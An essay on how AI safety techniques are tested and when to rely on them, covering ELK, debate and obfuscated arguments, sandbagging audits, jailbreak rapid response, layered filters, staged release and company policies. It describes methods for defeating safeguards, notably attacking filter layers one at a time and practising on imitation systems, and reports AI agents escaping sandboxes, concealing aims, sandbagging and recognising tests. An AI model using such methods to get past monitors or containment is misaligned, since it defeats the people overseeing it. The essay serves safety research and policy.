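The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, looks for failures before there is anything to run. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show if the AI follows a given plan, and people approve plans whose forecasts look good. But some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts look just as good as those of plans that keep the diamond safe. The predictor must have taken the tampering into account to forecast the picture correctly, so the researchers want to train a "reporter" that can use this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

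The research proceeds as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a possible situation in which the training would produce a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer, even though the predictor has the right information. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. The builder may argue that the situation is impossible, or that training wouldn't go that way. If those arguments fail, the builder has to propose something new.

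| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to judge correctly | It learns to predict what a person watching the camera would believe, and is wrong whenever tampering would fool that person |
| Have someone operate the vault, try to fool other people, and record what really happened | It learns to predict what an extremely thorough person would conclude, and misses tricks that depend on facts no human knows |
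| Use AI assistants to extend human knowledge first | The predictor may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than an assistant needs to explain it |
| Find the best possible model of the world and have people reason with it | That model may have no concept of a "diamond", so people can't use it to answer the question |

The first counterexample has the same structure as the case of the sleeper agent whose trigger the testers never tried. An honest reporter and one that imitates human judgement give identical answers on all the training data, so a perfect score doesn't show which one training has produced.

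In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC said that it could describe such a failure for every training strategy it had thought of so far, but that these situations might or might not come up in practice. The method's main weakness is that it can reject a technique that would have worked on every model anyone ever built. But a round of the game takes some thought rather than a training run, and it can cover models far more capable than any that exist. Christiano and colleagues say that a proposal with no known counterexample would be ready for testing in practice, but they don't treat it as proven.

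### Arguments too long to check

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who couldn't have solved the problem alone judges between them. Proponents hope that an honest debater can always lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument.

In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported tests of this idea on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters at first did well by evading questions or changing the meaning of their words, and the team changed the rules to prevent each tactic. For example, the team let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, so that the opponent couldn't quietly redefine a word. The team couldn't prevent a later tactic, in which dishonest debaters built long arguments containing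 a mistake that neither side could locate. The researchers called these obfuscated arguments.

A very large number with prime factors that nobody can find illustrates the basic idea. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there is no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater can prove by other means that the number has factors, so one of those two claims must be false, but can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest proof. In the physics debates, though, they couldn't find a reliable difference between honest and obfuscated arguments.

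The judge can't reliably find a mistake in a long argument by checking a few steps. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false and the judge has time to check 20, the chance of finding the mistake is 2%. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 discussion, explains that even a short calculation by an AI can become impossibly long when written out in steps a person can judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a fix. One debater, the prover, still divides the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim instead of having to pick out the false one. In the example with prime factors, an estimator who can't find a factor could reasonably say that each claim has an even chance of being true, so the honest debater no longer faces the impossible task in the earlier rules. The mathematical proof for this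 method covers only idealised debaters, and experiments like the ones in 2020 are needed to test whether it works for real arguments.

Debate benefited from being tested early. Theoretical results already supported it, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the mistake. Tests in which a few people argued about physics showed how much those results depended on that assumption, years before anyone might have relied on debate to supervise a powerful model.

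### The first model able to defeat the technique

The hardest objection to this testing is that a technique may work for years only because no model has yet been capable of defeating it. Suppose an audit works only if the model can't tell it from ordinary use. However long developers test models that lack this ability, they learn only that it takes a more capable model than any tested so far. The first model that can recognize the audit will also pass it, so the developer will record the audit's failure as another success.

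Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument for planning around the worst case. They fear that any method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail very quickly once the systems become superhuman in important areas, perhaps with little warning and too little time to develop another method.

One answer is to train today's models to behave like a more dangerous model. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained models to sandbag directly instead of waiting for one that could work out how to do it. This gives auditors a harder opponent than current models would otherwise provide, and a technique that fails against it needs more work. Success is less informative, because people chose the planted strategy and a more capable model might find one that they wouldn't think of. Researchers also can't be sure that their test is harder than the real case would be. Taylor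 and colleagues say that a model which reasons about its strategy might be easier to catch than theirs, because auditors could read its reasoning, or harder, if it adapted to resist them.

A theoretical argument can in principle cover models of any capability, which experiments on existing models cannot. But it may depend on a false assumption, as SIKE's design and the early case for debate both did. For now, theory is probably more useful for rejecting techniques and identifying the assumptions that promising ones depend on than for certifying that any technique will work.

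The third reply is that capabilities usually improve in steps, so developers can retest a technique after each step to see whether it is getting weaker. If an audit finds 90% of planted faults in one generation of models, 75% in the next and 50% in the one after, the developer has been warned. Evaluation awareness offers some support for this view. Testers noticed it in models' reasoning before anyone had shown that a model had used it to conceal a dangerous aim. But the warning depends on evaluation awareness continuing to appear in that reasoning, and on each step being small. If a company moves to a much more capable model in one jump, its audits may find 90% of the faults in two successive generations and none in the third, because the new model has learned to hide them.

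## When is a technique ready to be relied on?

Developers who agree about how well a technique has withstood attack may still disagree about whether to rely on it. Some would expose it to a long period of public attack first. Others would release it early and fix what breaks, or combine several imperfect techniques so that they don't depend much on any one. Each policy suits some kinds of failure and would be reckless for others.

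### Attack it in public first

People who want to wait can cite how earlier defences failed. Most of the accepted defences that failed did so within about two years, often against standard tools, and there had been little sign of the problems in their inventors' own tests.

A late failure also does more damage than an early one. Suppose a company starts using a new audit for hidden goals and, because the audit seems to work so well, stops having people review the model's actions. If the audit turns out to be broken a year later, the company has to replace it and rebuild the review team, and a year of actions will have gone unreviewed. The failures of SIKE and Rainbow did relatively little damage because cryptographers broke both schemes while NIST was still deciding whether to standardize them.

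Waiting has drawbacks too. If a better filter spends two years in public testing, users have the worse one during that time. The developer may also learn very little from the wait, because skilled people rarely attack something that nobody uses. And by the end, the company will probably have replaced the model that the filter was protecting.

### Release it and repair it

Other researchers doubt that anyone can build a safeguard that withstands every attack, and would put the effort into reacting quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer can learn from a single successful jailbreak. They showed the defender one example of each of six known jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to different forbidden requests. The defender used these imitations, along with harmless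 requests, to retrain the filter that checks users' messages.

The retrained filter reduced the success rate of the same six strategies by a factor of more than 240. Success rates fell by a factor of more than 15 on variants the filter had never seen, such as requests disguised in Morse code instead of simple ciphers. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% when the filter learned only from the original examples and about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

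These results are impressive for one example per strategy, but the test was static. The researchers had chosen the variants in advance, and nobody adapted their attacks to what the retrained filter blocked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks to exploit it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is the hardest part if the attacker's conversation looks like a chemistry student's.

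Repairing a system after a new jailbreak is discovered works only if the developer learns of the jailbreak before criminals have made much use of it, can update the system quickly, and can tolerate the failures that happen in the meantime. The method is unsuitable when one answer is enough to cause a disaster, because the repair would come too late.

Real use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that none of the existing tests had covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Running the old tests for longer would probably not have found these problems.

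### Rely on several layers

Defence in depth means stacking safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Supporters argue that no layer then needs to be perfect. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested such a system, which they built from open models. One filter checked the request, a language model answered it, and a second filter checked the answer. An existing attack that rephrases requests persuasively never succeeded on a set of requests whose answers could cause severe harm. The team then developed a separate attack for each layer, and the combined attack succeeded on 71% of those requests.

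The attack worked because an attacker could tell which layer had blocked each attempt. Suppose there are three layers and each lets through one disguise in 100. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed has to find three working disguises at once, which takes about a million tries on average. An attacker who also knows which layer blocked it can find them one after another in about 300 tries. Castryck and Decru gained a similar advantage against SIKE by guessing its key in pieces.

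Without any filters, the attack that combined the disguises did worse than the rephrasing attack alone, because the model had more to do and answered less well. So the layers still gave some protection even when the attacker defeated all of them.

The layers also made the attack more expensive. Developing it took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or about $1,500 at $3 an hour. The search for a way past the first filter used 20 runs of 1,024 rounds, with 16 requests per round, so it must have taken more than 300,000 queries. A company that watches for users who are blocked repeatedly should notice the search long before it ends. This is the best argument for layers, since a delay of a few days may give another safeguard time to catch the attacker.

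But the team also found a less conspicuous method. It developed the disguises on an imitation of the system, which took 15 processor hours, and then used them on the real one. This succeeded on 33% of requests, with at most 40 queries for each. The figure slightly overstates what an attacker could achieve, because the team chose the best disguises by trying them on the target's individual filters.

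McKenzie and colleagues set their filters to block 15% of harmless requests, which is too many for most products, but large companies can afford better filters. The team reports that attacking one component at a time also exposed weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. They suggest making all refusals look alike, and running every layer on every request so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer blocked it. Companies can make these changes without inventing a better filter. They should also avoid publishing models that closely resemble their private filters, since attackers can practise on them.

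### What kind of failure would it be?

Much of this disagreement disappears once people specify what they would be relying on. It matters whether the developer could notice, repair and undo a failure, and whether the other safeguards would fail for the same reason. The answers are very different for a filter on a company's own servers, a safeguard in a model whose weights anyone can download, and an alignment method for a highly capable system.

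| | Filter on the company's servers | Safeguard in published weights | Alignment method for a highly capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer undo a failure? | It can close accounts, but can't take back an answer | No | Perhaps not, if the system has acted to prevent it |
| Will the developer notice? | Often, if it reviews conversations | Rarely, because the model runs on other people's machines | Not if the system conceals it |
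| Can the developer repair it? | Usually within days or weeks | Only in the next model | Only while it still controls the system |
| Do other safeguards fail too? | If they share a blind spot | Usually, since the user can remove them all | If they need the system's cooperation or use similar models |

The hosted filter suits a policy of early release and quick repair. Anthropic blocked the reported bypass of Fable 5 within weeks, though the fix caused more false alarms. It has since promised to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and says it is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But the harm a filter lets through can be permanent even if the filter is easy to repair. If the filter blocks access to knowledge that could be used to start an epidemic, the developer also needs a long test or another layer of protection.

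Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't quickly repair a failed safeguard, and additional layers of protection give little help. The developer therefore has to depend on testing before release, by attackers who are allowed to switch off the filters and retrain the model. If they can restore a dangerous ability with little effort, the developer shouldn't rely on the safeguard at all, however well the original model refuses requests.

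The alignment method is the hardest case because none of the three policies is enough. Long testing may only show that no model so far could defeat the method. Repair depends on noticing the failure, and the layers may not be independent. If a developer uses a copy of a model to monitor it, for example, both copies might have the same hidden aim. Layers that would work even if the model were hostile, such as cutting off its internet access, are more useful here than monitoring by a similar model.

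Even those layers can fail. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer may therefore be relying on a safety technique before it has released anything, because the test itself is safe only if the agents can't get out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the attack that the company shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) for containment.

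### A rule for stopping

A developer also has to decide when more testing isn't worth the delay. Suppose a new safeguard will face 10,000 hours of attack after release, and a break would cause $100 million of harm. The formula for surviving another spell of attack gives these chances of at least one break:

| Hours of testing without a break | Chance of a break after release | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
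| 1,000 | 91% | $91 million |
| 10,000 | 50% | $50 million |
| 100,000 | 9% | $9 million |

The developer should keep testing as long as this reduces the expected loss (the chance of a break multiplied by the loss it would cause) by more than the cost of the extra testing and delay. Going from 1,000 hours of testing to 10,000 reduces the expected loss by $41 million. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 reduces it by another $41 million but takes ten times as many extra hours, so each hour is worth a tenth as much.

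To find the stopping point, let *t* be the hours tested so far, *s* the hours of attack expected after release, *L* the loss from a break, and *c* the cost of another hour of testing. The chance of a break is s/(t + s), and one more clean hour reduces it by about s/(t + s)². The developer stops when

L × s/(t + s)² = c, or t = √(Ls/c) − s

Suppose 100 testers do 4,000 hours of work a week, and their wages and the delay together cost $8 million a week, or $2,000 per hour of testing. With a loss of $100 million, the formula gives about 12,400 hours, or three weeks. The chance of a break is still 45% then, so the expected loss is about $45 million. More testing is no longer worth its cost, but that doesn't make the safeguard ready. If the benefits of relying on it are worth less than $45 million, the developer should keep the safeguard and find a way not to depend on it.

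How long to test depends heavily on the loss a break would cause. If the developer could fix any break within a day and limit the harm to $5 million, even the first hour of testing would save only about $500, so the developer should release immediately. If a break would cost $10 billion, the developer should test for about 214,000 hours, which would take these testers a year. The chance of a break would then be about 4.5%, and the expected loss would be nearly $450 million. People who want years of testing and people who want to release and repair may therefore be applying the same rule but assuming different losses.

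Hiring more testers can help because it shortens the delay, which is part of the cost of testing. If delay accounts for $7.2 million of the $8 million weekly cost and wages account for the rest, 1,000 testers would lower the cost per hour of testing to $380. If a break would cost $100 million, the developer could afford about 41,000 hours, finish in a week, and reduce the chance of a break to about 20%. This works only if the extra testers don't spend their time repeating each other's attacks.

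The numbers are as rough as the survival formula behind them, and a developer with a good reason to trust the design could stop testing earlier. They are also valid only if the tests would have found the failure if it was there, which may be false for a model that conceals its aims. If the possible loss is too large to quantify, the rule gives no point at which to stop testing, so the developer has to change the system so that one failure can't cause that loss.

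### Let reliance grow

After laboratory tests, a developer can increase its reliance on a technique in stages. It might first run a new monitor alongside the old one without acting on the new one's alarms, then use it to protect a small group of users, and later use it for everyone while people continue to check a sample of its decisions. The developer would remove the other checks only after these stages.

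Stages don't make a break less likely. Suppose a safeguard has survived 1,000 hours of testing, and the developer releases it in three stages that bring the total hours of attack to 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000. The chance of getting through all three is

(1,000/2,000) × (2,000/5,000) × (5,000/10,000) = 1/10

This is the same as the chance of surviving the whole period without stages. But a break now tends to happen when less depends on the safeguard. Suppose it would cost $1 million in the first stage, $10 million in the second and $100 million in the third. The chances that the first break comes in each stage are 50%, 30% and 10%, so the expected loss from it is

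0.5 × $1 million + 0.3 × $10 million + 0.1 × $100 million = $13.5 million

If the developer had gone straight to full reliance, the expected loss would have been $90 million.

This saving depends on the developer noticing the break and on attackers using their methods as soon as they find them. A criminal who discovers a jailbreak during the first stage may keep it secret until more people have access, or until the developer has removed the other checks. A model with hidden aims would have the same reason to wait. Staged release is therefore better at revealing accidents and impatient attackers than patient ones, so the developer should keep paying people to attack the safeguard at every stage.

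Companies already sometimes rely on a crude safeguard while they work on a precise one. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and people in other fields could use the model in the meantime.

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and public release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of the model's alignment, it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. Employees then give the model access to more of the company's systems, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research environment, to test whether the isolation can contain models that capable.

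The ability to stop a model quickly makes early stages safer. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI can now halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. But a person or monitor still has to recognise the problem and give the order.

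### What the rules require

A company pays for delay, while other people bear most of the harm from a failure. If it expected to pay only $10 million of the $100 million loss in the earlier example, an hour of testing would save it at most $1,000 and cost it $2,000, so it would have no financial reason to test. Laws and public commitments could correct this by requiring a certain amount of testing, but most instead describe a judgement the company must reach.

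OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" doesn't specify how much adversarial testing is enough, so it could mean 100 hours of failed attacks or 100,000.

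OpenAI is also revising the policy, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By then, OpenAI's Astra model had come close to the Critical level for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach that level.

In late September OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be safety cases, like the one Clymer and colleagues drafted for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI calls this ideal an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

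The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should repeatedly attack their isolated test environments using versions of the model from the training run. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers should review each safety case, any of them should be able to veto the run, and their performance reviews should cover safety. An unanswered high-priority alert should pause the run automatically.

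Giving each reviewer a veto is an improvement on a majority vote, since one person with a good objection can stop the run. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the decision to release a model. The word "repeatedly" is vague, since it could mean anything from two attacks on the test environment to 200.

For any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promises the US government "expanded early access" to the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with company staff to help the testers. Anthropic doesn't specify how early, and whether the testers find anything could easily depend on whether they have three days or three months.

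Anthropic is more cautious about the most capable models. In an earlier discussion of safety cases, it said it wasn't yet obvious how to rule out certain threats once AI systems have sophisticated strategic abilities. A company that can't argue convincingly that a method works won't be able to do so just by completing a fixed number of test hours.

Company policies are usually more specific about when to test a model than about how much effort to put into testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that they state when and how often the company must evaluate a model, for instance before release and during training. A schedule prevents a company from forgetting to test a new version, but the test can still be short.

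The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act. The final version requires independent outside evaluation, despite earlier talk of dropping it, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary but may shape expectations in other countries.

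According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company that signs the Code can avoid the requirement if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption is questionable for safeguards because it depends partly on benchmark performance, which AISI found to be only weakly linked to how well a model resists attack.

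California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it doesn't specify how many hours they must spend attacking a safeguard. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both this law and the European one. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and to some it uses only internally. In OpenAI's call for legislation, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress for mandatory national requirements based on a model's capabilities and promises to support state bills until Congress acts.

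A legal minimum of, say, 5,000 hours of testing would be easy to enforce, but a company could meet it by hiring inexperienced testers or running one program over and over. A better rule would require the company to state its stopping point before testing begins, explain what loss and what kind of attacker it has in mind, and let an independent evaluator challenge its reasoning. The company could still stop early, but it would have to explain why.

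### How much time do testers get?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some employees and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months previously. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

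Automation is a reasonable argument for shortening tests that consist of running known attacks or standard questions, since a program can finish in hours what used to take people weeks. The argument is less convincing for testing that depends on somebody having a new idea. Anthropic's week-long public test of its Constitutional Classifiers, for example, would have missed every complete success by an attacker if it had stopped after five days.

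By late 2026 OpenAI was accepting longer delays. After the Hugging Face incident it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and research delays, and that the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. In September, after a model in training got limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

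In November, OpenAI said that its new requirements were slowing its releases and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These delays show that a leading company can stop when it is worried. But OpenAI began the pauses after its models had got past the safeguards meant to contain them, so the pauses are better evidence that it is willing to fix problems than that it is willing to test for longer beforehand.
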